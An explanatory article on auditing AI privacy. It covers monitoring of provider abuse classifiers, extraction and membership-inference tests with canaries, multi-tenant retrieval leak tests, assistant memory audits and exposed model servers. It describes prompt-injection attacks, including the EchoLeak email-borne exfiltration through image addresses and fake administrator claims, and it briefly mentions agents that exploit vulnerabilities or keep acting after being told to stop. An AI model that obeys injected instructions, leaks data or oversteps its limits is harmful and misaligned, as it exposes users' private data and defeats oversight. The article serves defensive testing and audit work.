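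Every software update changes the hash, so a provider that retrains its classifier weekly would ask customers to approve 52 versions a year. Few customers could inspect even one, and the provider has good reason not to publish a classifier that attackers could practise against. One solution would be for a small, rarely changed program to load the secret classifier, give it the conversation and release only a category and a severity. An auditor could then inspect the small program thoroughly and accept that the classifier inside it will change.

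Even that channel can leak information. With 20 categories and five levels of severity, an alert has 100 possible values, or less than seven bits. That is far too little to hold a prompt, but one bit can reveal, for example, whether a bank's staff are discussing a particular takeover. A dishonest provider could train the classifier to signal "yes" with a rare combination of category and severity. To detect this, the customer would compare alerts with the conversations that triggered them and look for categories that don't fit.

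Attestation also covers only the programs that run under it. A request passes through other servers before it reaches the monitoring program, and any of them could save a copy if they handle readable text outside the protected environment. An auditor should draw the request's whole path and mark every point where the text is readable. Relying on the processor's signature also requires trusting its manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected processors.

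### When the customer investigates itself

Both new schemes move much of the investigator's work from the provider to the customer. In August, before EFS, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate the case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved much of the way towards OpenAI's position.

The customer can investigate some kinds of misuse better than the provider can. If a thief is using the insurer's API key, the insurer is the victim and knows things the provider doesn't, such as which servers should be using the key. The customer also has an advantage when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions, because it can ask the employee who started the agent what it was supposed to do. Both companies intend their systems to catch such agents, including ones that keep acting after a user has told them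 to stop or that exploit a vulnerability to get into an internal database.

The customer also has to pay for the work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. If a company receives 20 Safety Cases a week and each takes two hours, investigating them is a full-time job. A large bank already employs people who do this, but a firm of 60 people with one IT manager may leave the cases unopened. An auditor would then find that the detection system works as designed but hardly any cases are investigated.

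Self-investigation is weakest when the customer is the offender. A company set up to run scams will receive an alert about its scams and can ignore it. OpenAI can still restrict the account, but must decide based on the category and severity, without reading the conversations. If the company appeals, it can choose which conversations to share. As a safeguard, the index could contain a hash of every stored record. OpenAI could then tell whether the company had altered or left out any records, without having read them beforehand.

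An attacker can also spread the work across several customers' accounts. A thief with keys stolen from an insurer, a hospital and a retailer might use the first to look for vulnerable systems, the second to write code that exploits them and the third to sort the stolen data, so that each victim sees only one step. A provider that stores all three sets of conversations can compare them, much as the monitor tested by Brown and colleagues compares requests from different accounts. Both companies mention detecting patterns across accounts, but neither announcement specifies whether the automated systems compare one customer's content with another's. Without that comparison, the thief has a good chance of going unnoticed. If the systems do make it, each customer should ask what information about its conversations they use.

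The provider also learns less about its own mistakes. When its staff review flags, they learn which were false, and the provider can use those findings to measure and retrain the classifier. If the system sends customers 1,000 alerts and they confirm 50 as misuse, the other 950 could be false alarms, alerts nobody opened, or cases a customer preferred not to discuss. A published error rate would depend on customers reporting back, and an auditor would have to contact a sample of them to find out how many did.

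The customer may also have little time to review the records, because under OpenAI's scheme they expire after 30 days and an alert may come long after the first suspicious request. If the system detects a campaign on day 26, the customer has four days before the earliest record expires. If the employee responsible is on holiday that week, the customer can lose the earliest records, and OpenAI cannot supply another copy because it has only an index entry.

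## Testing whether a model gives away its training data

Even a provider that stores no conversations can leak private text, because the text may be in the model itself. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on 400,000 old claim letters, which means training an existing model further on a smaller collection. Some letters contain diagnoses or bank details. Access records can't show whether the model memorised any of them, so an auditor has to test the model. (Leaks from retrieved documents and from memory between sessions come from the application and need other tests.)

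The auditor can try to make the model reproduce a letter from its training data. The auditor can also plant made-up letters in the data before training and look for traces of them afterwards, or check whether the model's behaviour reveals that a particular letter was in the data.

### Getting the text back

An extraction test usually starts from a known training document. The tester gives the model perhaps the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Testers have mostly done this once per document with greedy sampling, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

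Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show that a single greedy sample can miss memorised text. They gave Pythia 12B, an open-weight research model, the opening of a training document. Greedy sampling reproduced the next 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so greedy sampling picked a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the original. With random sampling, which most chat products use, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage on each try.

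Users can try more than once, as attackers do in best-of-N jailbreaking. If one try produces the text with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For the Pythia passage, ten tries give an 83% chance. If q is 0.001, a single try will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 tries give a 63% chance of success. To succeed with probability p, an attacker needs ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) tries, which is about 3,000 for a 95% chance when q is 0.001.

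A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate q in one pass through the passage instead of making thousands of tries. q is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each given the text before it. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the results matched the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for models that fill in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. For these models, q is the product of each token's probability at the step where the model fills it in.

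An outsider who can't see the probabilities has to estimate q by counting how many tries produce the text. If 1,000 tries all fail, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% for q, which is still high enough for a determined attacker to succeed. Even if q is only 0.01%, an attacker who makes 50,000 tries has a 99% chance of getting the text, while the outsider's 1,000 tries would find nothing about 90% of the time.

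How much a rare success matters depends on the secret. Someone who extracts 5,000 possible card numbers can check them elsewhere, so one correct number is enough. Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't set an acceptable value of q. They suggest comparing the number of tries needed with the number an attacker could realistically make, which a provider can limit by capping requests. An auditor who relies on such a cap should test it too, since an attacker may get around it by using many accounts.

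### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, each of which appeared in only one training document. They didn't have the training data, so they confirmed the passages by searching the web by hand. They also found that larger models were more vulnerable.

That manual checking understated how well the attack worked. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) puts the GPT-2 total at about 600 confirmed passages, or 0.00001% of the training data. Nasr and colleagues then ran the same attack on nine open models whose training data is public, so that software could do the checking. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token passages from its training data. The researchers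 set the minimum at 50 tokens because that is twice the longest chance overlap (25 tokens) they found between new news articles and older training data.

Under older attacks, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model. An auditor who relied on those attacks would have reported that it leaked almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues then found a prompt that made it abandon its chat style and produce training data 150 times as often. By comparing its output with nine terabytes of web text, they recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200. The attack didn't work on the other production models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

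Nasr and colleagues also wanted to know how much memorised text a model would output if someone could query it forever. The fish-counting method from the earlier example of misusing accounts gave totals that were far too low, because some passages come up much more often than others. A small test can even rank two models wrongly. Pythia 1.4B at first produced more memorised text than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but its output of new passages fell off sooner, and GPT-Neo turned out to have memorised more.

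### Planting canaries

An extraction test on real letters exposes private data to the tester, and it can be hard to tell whether the model memorised a phrase or guessed it. Canaries avoid both problems. Carlini, who led the GPT-2 study, introduced them for this purpose with other colleagues in 2019.

Suppose the insurer adds a made-up letter to its training data with the sentence "The access code for Edmund Farrow's claim is 417203", using a randomly chosen code. After training, the tester has the model score all one million six-digit codes in that sentence and ranks them by probability. The canary's exposure is log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank):

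| Rank of the planted code | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 bits | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 bit | 1 in 2 |

A single canary with an exposure of 10 bits is good evidence of memorisation. But if the insurer plants 1,000 canaries, it should expect one to reach 10 bits by chance. Testers therefore make a second set of canaries in the same way, keep it out of the training data, and compare the two sets. The code also has to be random, since a model might rank 123456 near the top even if it was never trained on the letter.

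Some canaries reveal much more than others. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (June 2026), Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues had a model write the canaries. They asked it for realistic emails from an energy company and raised its temperature setting, which makes unlikely words more common. Moderately high temperatures produce emails that look nearly normal but contain odd phrases, and the highest produce gibberish. The method uses no private data, so staff can freely inspect the canaries.

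The Google researchers made 6,000 canaries of each type and planted a random half. They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on about 466,000 emails from Enron, the energy company whose internal mail became public during a federal investigation.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested a common way of sharing sensitive data, in which a company fine-tunes a model on private records, uses it to generate artificial ones, and releases only those. They generated 100,000 artificial emails and trained a second model on them. If the second model assigns higher probability to the planted canaries than to those that weren't planted, information about the planted ones must have passed through the artificial emails. The table compares this audit with an older one that counts pairs of neighbouring tokens. It shows the share of planted canaries each audit identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the others.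 Random guessing would identify 1%.

| Canary, planted ten times each | Older audit | New audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, temperature 2.0 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Model-written, temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Real Enron emails | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The older audit would have passed the artificial emails, even though the new one identified a third of the best canaries from them. The new audit would also have found very little if the testers had used canaries made only of random tokens. Random text is easy to recognise, but a model with limited capacity for fine-tuning has trouble learning it.

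The number of copies matters just as much. With three copies of each canary instead of ten, the best result fell from 32.7% to 2.8%. The ten-copy result is relevant to text that recurs in the insurer's letters, such as a long-standing customer's address, but much less relevant to a diagnosis that appears once. Ten copies of 3,000 canaries also made up 6.4% of the training data, and a company that planned to use the model would probably plant fewer. Releasing only the artificial emails still gave significant protection, since canaries were much easier to detect with access to the fine-tuned model.

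### Membership inference and epsilon

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer alone can leak private information. If an insurer trained a model only on cancer claims, anyone who can show that a customer's letter was in the training data learns something about that customer's health.

A common test measures how much more probable a record became through fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues take the logarithm of its probability under the fine-tuned model and subtract the logarithm of its probability under the original model. If the difference is above a threshold, the tester flags the record as a member of the fine-tuning data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the test flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags.

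These two rates can refute a claim of differential privacy, whose limit on one record's influence has two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). The probability of any outcome with the record can be at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ, a small allowance for rare failures. Now let the outcome be "the test labels this record a member". Its probability is the TPR if the record was in the training data and the FPR if it wasn't. So TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to:

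ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If a test catches 20% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, and δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(200), or about 5.3. A provider that claimed an ε of 1 would be wrong, because an ε of 1 limits the ratio of those two rates to about 2.7.

But the tester only has estimates of these rates. With 1,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% is a single false alarm, and one more would have doubled the rate. With no false alarms, the formula would give an infinite ε. To get a safe bound, the tester uses the lower confidence limit for the TPR and the upper confidence limit for the FPR.

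| Members flagged | Non-members flagged | ε from the observed rates | ε with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 5.3 | At least 3.5 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | Infinite | At least 3.9 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 100,000 | 5.3 | At least 5.0 |

The tester also has to fix the threshold before looking at the results, because choosing whichever threshold gives the highest ε exaggerates the leak. These intervals assume that the guesses are independent, as they are if the tester trains a fresh model for each one. That is too expensive for a large model. The tester can instead decide at random which of many records to include in a single training run, and use a version of the calculation designed for a single run.

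The estimate of ε also needs adjusting when canaries are repeated. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, a TPR of 32.7% at an FPR of 1% gives an ε of about 3.5, but this is for ten identical records. Differential privacy with a given ε for one record allows up to 10ε for ten copies, so, ignoring δ, the result is compatible with an ε as low as 0.35 for a single record.

### When the date gives the answer away

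All of this works best when the training records are chosen at random, but it's too late to do that with a deployed model. An auditor might instead use old Wikipedia pages as known members and pages written after training as known non-members. The test can then separate the two groups by the newer pages' topics and vocabulary, without using any information from the model.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a system that always gives the same output, whatever its training data. Such a system can't leak anything, but if the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, a test can tell them apart by their language, and a careless auditor will report a leak. A difference in topic has the same effect. If the insurer trained on letters about floods and the auditor's non-members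 are about car accidents, the test may only be telling the two topics apart.

Their correction, published in May, starts with a second classifier that estimates how likely each text is to be in the training data, using the text alone and no access to the audited model. If that estimate is 99%, a correct guess about the text is hardly evidence of a leak, so the auditor discards most such guesses. If the estimate is near 50%, the auditor usually keeps the guess. The auditor then calculates the bound from the remaining guesses, without retraining the model.

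Cebere and colleagues tried this on a small GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. A separate GPT-2 model generated the non-members. They measured leakage with μ, an alternative to ε. Telling members from non-members is about as hard as telling which of two bell curves a number came from, when both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. The last column converts μ into the share of correct guesses by the best possible attacker when half the records are members.

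| After 150 passes through the training data | Lower bound for μ | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 1.86 | 82% |
| With the correction | 0.67 to 0.76 | 63% to 65% |

The range in the last row comes from six text-only classifiers. The uncorrected figure isn't a valid bound, even though the members and non-members were similar enough that these classifiers had an AUC of only 0.64 to 0.68. AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model was also trained on its data 150 times, which gave it far more opportunity to memorise than a large model usually gets.

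If the members and non-members differ too much, the audit can't measure leakage even after correction. An earlier study of Pythia models used Enron emails as members and emails from a spam collection as non-members. Text-only classifiers told the two groups apart with an AUC of about 0.98, and the corrected bound fell to zero. A bound of zero here is therefore not evidence that the model leaks nothing.

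Members and non-members can also be too similar. Suppose the insurer sets aside a random 10% of its letters as non-members, but most claims generate several nearly identical letters. The model will have trained on close copies of many of the non-members, so both groups will get similar scores, and the audit may find little leakage in a model that has memorised a great deal. A provider that knows which records the auditor will use as non-members could also cause this on purpose, by training on them or on close copies. Cebere and colleagues therefore see an advantage in using non-members that the provider couldn't have had at training time, even though these usually differ in date from the members.

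### Auditing a production model in 3,200 calls

Most membership tests need the probability a model gives each token, but production APIs return few or none of these probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses only the text a model returns. It checks whether a whole dataset was in the training data.

The tester gives the model part of a document and asks for the next token, then repeats the request with excerpts from three similar documents placed in front. The excerpts often help the model predict the token if it wasn't trained on the dataset, but they help less, and may even lead it away from the right answer, if it has memorised the text. The excerpts change the prediction at only about one position in ten, so the tester picks 16 promising positions per document, where the excerpts contain the same run of words. With two requests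 per position, an audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 calls.

On 11 open-weight models with known training data, the test separated datasets used in training from those that weren't with an AUC of 0.952. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 9 of 179 datasets not used in training, it detected 116 of the 129 that were. It was much weaker on individual documents, with an AUC of 0.780, so it could help show that a model had trained on a hospital's archive but not that it had trained on one patient's file.

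Most of the unseen datasets were newer than the models, which raises the problem of dates again. A classifier given only the texts reached an AUC of 0.718. Lau and colleagues therefore took two datasets that such a classifier could separate perfectly and compared versions of a small model fine-tuned on neither, both, or just one of them. The test barely separated the datasets when the model had been trained on neither or both (AUC 0.51 and 0.53), but separated them well when it had been trained on only one (0.95 and 0.96). This is good evidence that the score depends on what the model was trained on and not just on differences between the texts.

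The researchers then ran the test on five production models, for at most $133 in total, and the results were inconclusive for all five. Without the excerpts, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied as an assistant about 93% of the time instead of continuing the document. Opus got the highest possible score on a set of mathematics problems, but that score was based on three changed tokens in a single document. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the datasets that the researchers expected to find in the training data scored close to the 2026 control datasets.

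Such tests may get harder to run. This one requires the caller to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow for newer models. More capable models also predict more tokens correctly with or without the excerpts, so there are fewer changes to count.

### What the provider can test and an outsider can't

| Test | Provider | Outsider with API access |
|---|---|---|
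| Extraction | Uses real openings, calculates q directly, and searches the whole training set for matches | Guesses openings, counts successes, and compares the output with public text or its own documents |
| Canaries | Plants them at random and ranks every candidate | Can plant them only in data it supplies |
| Membership inference | Holds out random records and reads the model's probabilities | Usually has non-members from another date or source, and few probabilities or none |
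| Filters and request limits | Can test the model with and without them | Tests the service as users get it |

The provider's tests measure what the model has memorized, which can differ widely from what an outsider can get out of it. According to Nasr and colleagues, earlier studies found that many models could complete roughly 1% of their training data when prompted with about 50 tokens of the original. An attacker without the original text can't prompt for most of it so directly. But a patient's former employer may well have the first half of a medical letter, so the provider's test isn't unrealistic.

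A customer that fine-tunes a model is between the two. The insurer knows its own letters, can plant canaries among them and can hold some back at random. But if its supplier's API doesn't return probabilities, it can't calculate exposure and has to rely on repeated tries. It also can't hold back data from the model's original training. Regulators that run extraction tests from outside face the same limits.

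An outsider's one advantage is testing the live service, where extracting training data proves that the filters failed. A provider can't tell whether its filters work by testing only the model without them, but if it tests only with them on, it may miss training text that a new prompt later extracts.

### Why a clean result is not a guarantee

Many audits measure memorisation by the probability a model assigns to a record's words as it processes the record from the beginning. In August, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) proved in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that such scores can miss a leak completely. A record can score as if the model never memorised it even though someone can extract it word for word, and a record that nobody can extract can score high. Testing more records doesn't help, because the scores don't contain the information needed to tell whether a record can be extracted. When the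 researchers planted several kinds of leak in real language models, none of the audits they tried caught all of them.

The result also matters when the insurer must remove a policyholder's letter from its model. Even if the insurer shows that the letter's words have become improbable, someone may still be able to extract them.

Che and colleagues recommend testing extraction separately and stating which measure each finding uses. For extraction tests, they also recommend using canaries that are hard to guess and reporting how often someone could guess them without the model. In one of their experiments, on a model trained with an ε of 4, guessing alone reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below a threshold of about 9 bits and none of the 39 above it. Nine bits is equivalent to a random choice among about 500 possibilities, so a six-digit code is well above the threshold and a person's age is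 below it.

By the same reasoning, how well a given ε protects a secret depends on how easy the secret is to guess. Differential privacy multiplies the chance of guessing a secret by at most e^ε. With an ε of 5.3, an attacker's chance of guessing a random six-digit code in one try rises from one in a million to at most one in 5,000, which may be acceptable. For a diagnosis that a stranger would guess correctly 10% of the time, the same ε allows a success rate of over 99%. A provider that reports an ε should therefore say what kind of secret it is meant to protect.

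*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (Yash More, 2024) found that slightly changing a prompt, or attacking a smaller or earlier version of the same model, extracted different training data. Combining attacks extracted up to twice as much, even when developers had removed duplicates from the training data. An auditor should therefore ask which older and smaller versions are still available, since testing only the newest one may miss training data that the others reveal.

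Only a mathematical proof about the training method can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and differentially private training provides one. Providers of large models rarely use it throughout training because it makes the models less useful and would require expensive changes to how they train. If the insurer uses differentially private training for fine-tuning, the guarantee covers the claim letters but not the data the original model learned from.

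A guarantee can also be too weak to offer meaningful protection. Mitchell and colleagues trained a small model with a tiny amount of the random noise that differential privacy requires. The proof showed only that μ was at most about 13,000, a level at which an attacker could identify members with practical certainty. Every older type of canary gave an estimate below 1.35, the level at which an attacker can catch 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members. Only the new model-written canaries gave estimates above 1.35. An auditor using the older canaries would have found no cause for concern, and the researchers describe low measured leakage as "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for calling a model private.

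## Testing the deployed application for leaks

A model that has memorised nothing can still reveal one company's contracts to another if the application puts them in its prompt. Finding faults like this requires testing the whole application, including its logins, search, memory and tools.

### A test plan for two companies

Suppose a developer runs an assistant for a brewery and a shipping firm and keeps both firms' documents in one search index. The assistant can look up documents, remember earlier conversations and send email. At each firm, all staff may read the handbook, but only managers may read the salary file.

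Search is an obvious place for a leak because it ranks passages by how well they match the question, regardless of who is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested this by loading 100 documents for each of three made-up tenants (organisations or departments that share a system) and having users of one tenant send 300 queries about another's documents. Without a permission filter, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage, but none did with the filter.

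Arceo and Narsing help develop the software they tested, and 300 clean results alone would only put the leak rate below about 1%. The filter's design is a better reason to trust it, because it removes forbidden passages before they reach the model. But the filter depends on correct ownership labels, which the experiment assumed. If someone uploads the brewery's price list under the shipping firm's account, the filter will treat it as the shipping firm's document.

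The tester starts by planting canary documents for both firms. The brewery's salary file might include an invented employee, Odile Brandt, with a salary of £61,370 and the payroll code KV-58213. Software can search the assistant's answers for the code, while the name and salary help catch answers that omit it. Both firms' canaries should cover the same subjects, since a question about salaries is more likely to bring up the wrong firm's file if both firms have one. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) uses similar documents to detect whether a provider trains on retrieved text. It recommends realistic documents and closely matched queries, so that the tester can confirm that the assistant retrieves the documents.

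The tester then creates a manager's and a junior's account at each firm and writes down who should be able to read what.

| Test user | Brewery handbook | Brewery salaries | Shipping handbook | Shipping salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brewery manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brewery junior | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shipping manager | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shipping junior | No | No | Yes | No |

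Testing starts with the six permitted combinations, because an assistant that can't find anything will also pass every leak test. In one of Arceo and Narsing's experiments, the software searched the whole store and then removed forbidden passages. It leaked nothing, but as the store grew from 100 to 50,000 passages, the share of relevant passages in its top five results fell from 100% to 0.2%. Other tenants' passages had filled the search results before the filter removed them.

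For each of the ten forbidden combinations, the tester sends 300 queries, or 3,000 in all. Some ask for the file outright, and others ask for a summary that would draw on it. Some repeat, word for word, a question that a manager has just asked, in case the application reuses the manager's answer. The tester then searches for canaries in four places. The results here are invented:

| Where the tester looks | Forbidden queries that exposed a canary |
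|---|---|
| Answers | 2 |
| Citations, including document titles | 9 |
| Tool calls, such as emails | 1 |
| Log of passages given to the model | 140 |

The developer had relied on a system prompt instructing the model to ignore the other firm's documents, and the model usually followed that instruction. A tester who read only the answers would have found two failures, although the application had given the model forbidden text 140 times. The fix is to apply the permission filter during the search.

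The log itself can leak data if both firms' administrators use the same dashboard. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) therefore measures leaks through shared logs and database credentials separately from leaks through prompts. Response times can also reveal information, and searching answers for canaries won't detect this. If a server reuses work from earlier prompts, it may respond faster to text that another user has already sent. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) reports experiments in which Wu and colleagues recovered large portions of other users' queries from a shared service, and warns that such hidden channels can exist without any explicit bug.

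Finally, the tester deletes the brewery's salary file. Odile Brandt's salary may remain in the search index and, because the manager has already asked about it, in a saved answer or the assistant's memory. After the deletion period the developer promised, the manager asks again in a new conversation, and so does a second manager who has never asked. If only the first manager gets the salary, memory is the likely source. If both do, the tester rewords the question. A saved answer will often fail to match the new wording, but a search will usually find the file if it is still in the index. The tester should also change a manager's account to a junior's and use it to ask about a salary file that still exists, because applications can be slow to apply new permissions.

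### What 3,000 clean queries show

After the repair, the tester plants new canaries, repeats the 3,000 forbidden queries and finds none of the canaries in any of the four places. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate for queries like these is 0.1%. The bound for any one combination of user and document is 1%, because each had only 300 queries. If staff send 20,000 such queries a month, a leak rate of 0.1% would mean 20 leaks a month.

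To apply the bound to ordinary use, the tester has to draw the queries at random from those staff ask. The queries also have to differ, because 3,000 rewordings of the same ten questions are closer to ten tests than to 3,000.

Attackers choose their queries deliberately, so random testing can miss a leak that they would find. Suppose one wording in a million gets past the application's defences. Ordinary users will rarely use it, and a test of 3,000 random queries has only a 0.3% chance of including it. But an attacker who finds it by studying the application's responses can use it repeatedly.

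An attacker can also combine several accounts. Some services add random noise to their search results to give each account a differential privacy guarantee with a stated ε. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) shows that leakage grows with the square root of k when k accounts with access to the same index work together. An attacker with a hundred accounts could therefore learn roughly as much as ten times the stated ε would allow. A tester who examines each account separately would miss this extra leakage.

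The position of the filter is better evidence of whether the application can withstand determined attackers than another 3,000 queries would be. Arceo and Narsing also sent 90 queries containing prompt injections, such as false claims to be an administrator. Without the filter, 62% to 80% of them retrieved another tenant's data, but none did with it, because the search removes forbidden passages regardless of the prompt. The tester should check that the filter runs on the developer's server. If it runs on the user's computer, an attacker can alter the program to skip it.

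### What commercial assistants remember

Long-term memory is harder to test from outside, because the tester can't see everything the provider has stored. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people, each with about 83 personal facts ranging from phone numbers to illnesses, and chose unusual details that an assistant would be unlikely to guess.

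The invented user gave the assistants these facts in two ways. In ordinary conversations, the user mentioned them while asking for help with a task. In other conversations, the user pasted in a document containing phrases such as "remember this" and asked for something like a summary. The researchers tested the assistants with all memory on, with chat history deleted but saved memory kept, and with both deleted. After deleting both, they waited 48 hours before asking questions.

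They began the direct questions with "What do you remember about me?" and then asked for each fact by name. In the adversarial questions, they set a task that required the fact, demanded that the assistant complete a sentence within 60 seconds, or claimed that an authorised person urgently needed the information.

The researchers deleted the chat history but kept saved memory, and found evidence that ChatGPT had stored 81% of the facts from ordinary conversations. The figure was about 59% for Replika, 40% for Copilot, 34% for Gemini and 31% for Claude. With pasted documents, it rose to 65% for Copilot and 47% for Claude.

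The page where users view their saved memories often left out facts the assistant had stored, so an auditor can't treat it as a complete list. ChatGPT's page showed 40% of the facts, but asking about them one by one revealed 71%. For Claude, both methods found 25%.

Adversarial questions usually produced fewer disclosures than direct ones, but they revealed different facts. Copilot denied knowing one user's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it in response to an adversarial question. With all memory on, Replika revealed no health facts when asked directly but revealed them every time a task called for them.

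The table shows how often direct questions brought out the correct fact before and after the researchers deleted the saved memory.

| Product | Ordinary conversations: memory kept | Ordinary conversations: all deleted | Pasted documents: memory kept | Pasted documents: all deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35% | 27% | 46% | 28% |
| Gemini | 10% | 0% | 21% | 8% |
| Copilot | 25% | 24% | 33% | 2% |
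| Claude | 10% | 1% | 19% | 5% |
| Replika | 26% | 13% | 21% | 18% |

ChatGPT's result is the most worrying because, even after deletion, it disclosed a user's ulcerative colitis and H-1B visa approval, both of which would be hard to guess. Copilot's result is odd because deletion removed almost everything from the pasted documents but hardly anything from ordinary conversations. Deletion may have failed or been delayed on some accounts, and with only two invented people, one such failure could change the figures a lot.

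The lowest rates may not reflect real leaks. Claude's 1% is 0.6% before rounding, and the more accurate of the two models that graded the answers disagreed with human labels about 1% of the time. Anyone repeating the study could ask the same questions in new accounts that had never received the facts, to measure how often guesses and grading errors look like disclosures. Jarin and colleagues also warn that their rates aren't upper limits, because they used fairly simple attacks.

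An assistant that tells users their own secrets may have broken a promise to delete them, but it hasn't leaked data to an outsider. The researchers therefore also tested whether Gemini would put remembered facts into emails to other people. They counted a fact as disclosed only if it appeared in the email that arrived but not in the current conversation. With all memory on, Gemini sent 59 of the facts at least once, and the overall disclosure rate was 31.9%. The other assistants didn't send email on their own in the experiment, so the researchers couldn't compare products.

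### Instructions hidden in outside content

The researchers wrote the prompts for the Gemini test themselves, but an outsider can try something similar through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in content the assistant will read. The model receives the outsider's text and the user's request in the same context and may treat both as instructions. The attack can work only if the assistant can access private data, read text from outsiders and send data out. Many office assistants can do all three.

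In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and put internal data into the web address of an image. Loading the image then sent the data to the attacker's server, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

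An investigator would need several records to trace such a leak. The retrieval log would show an email from outside the company in the same context as internal files. The stored answer would contain an image address with an unusually long string, and the company's web traffic log might show a request to that address. If an assistant sends data by email instead, the tool-call log will show the recipient. Microsoft's audit record for Copilot would show only part of this evidence, because it leaves out the text of the answer.

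A tester can check for such flaws safely by emailing a test account an instruction to load an address on the tester's own server and include a canary code in the request. If a request with the code arrives, the application has failed. If none arrives, the tester needs the logs to find out why. The application may have blocked the outside address, which would also stop a differently worded email, or the model may have ignored this instruction, in which case another wording might work.

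### What GPT apps send to other companies

Some applications send out personal data by design. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that users can publish, and their creators can connect them to outside services through "Actions". Each Action specifies data fields, such as an email address or a location, which the model fills in from the conversation. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro et al., 2026) examined 44,102 fields in 5,286 GPTs, using data collected in 2024.

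About 35% of the fields were classed as sensitive or identifying. A third of these were languages or web addresses, which are often harmless. Another third could receive a user's whole message or conversation, whatever it contained.

The researchers also compared the fields with the GPTs' privacy policies. The policy fully covered the data sent in 792 GPTs, or 15%, but 753 of those sent no personal data. The other 39 were about 1% of the roughly 4,000 GPTs that asked for personal data.

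Carrillo and colleagues tested what GPTs send by setting up their own servers to receive the data from three Actions. The weather Action sent only the location the user typed. A CV-building Action filled in every field it could from the prompt. The third Action's instructions were to send the user's original message with names and other sensitive details masked, but the full message arrived unmasked. Three Actions are too few to estimate how common this is, and newer models may follow the masking instruction better. But the method requires few resources, and a tester could use it on the brewery's assistant by temporarily replacing each outside service with a server that records what it receives.

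### Model servers open to the internet

An organisation that runs its own model can also leave the server open to strangers. In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) used an internet search engine for servers to find 320,102 public services running any of 15 common tools in April 2025. More than 40% used plain HTTP, which doesn't encrypt prompts or answers in transit. The total overstates the number of separate machines running language models, because two internet addresses accounted for 6,206 of the services and 24,531 were Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use for many other purposes.

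About half the services ran Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. When the researchers sent requests without a password to 877 of these servers, 35% replied, but many of the replies were meaningless stock text. Excluding that text, the figure was 15%, and a later test of all 155,423 Ollama services gave almost the same result. Most of the replies revealed only details such as the software version or which models were running. The addresses for generating text answered in only 0.19% of cases. The share of servers that strangers could use may be higher, because a request can fail if it names a model the server doesn't have.

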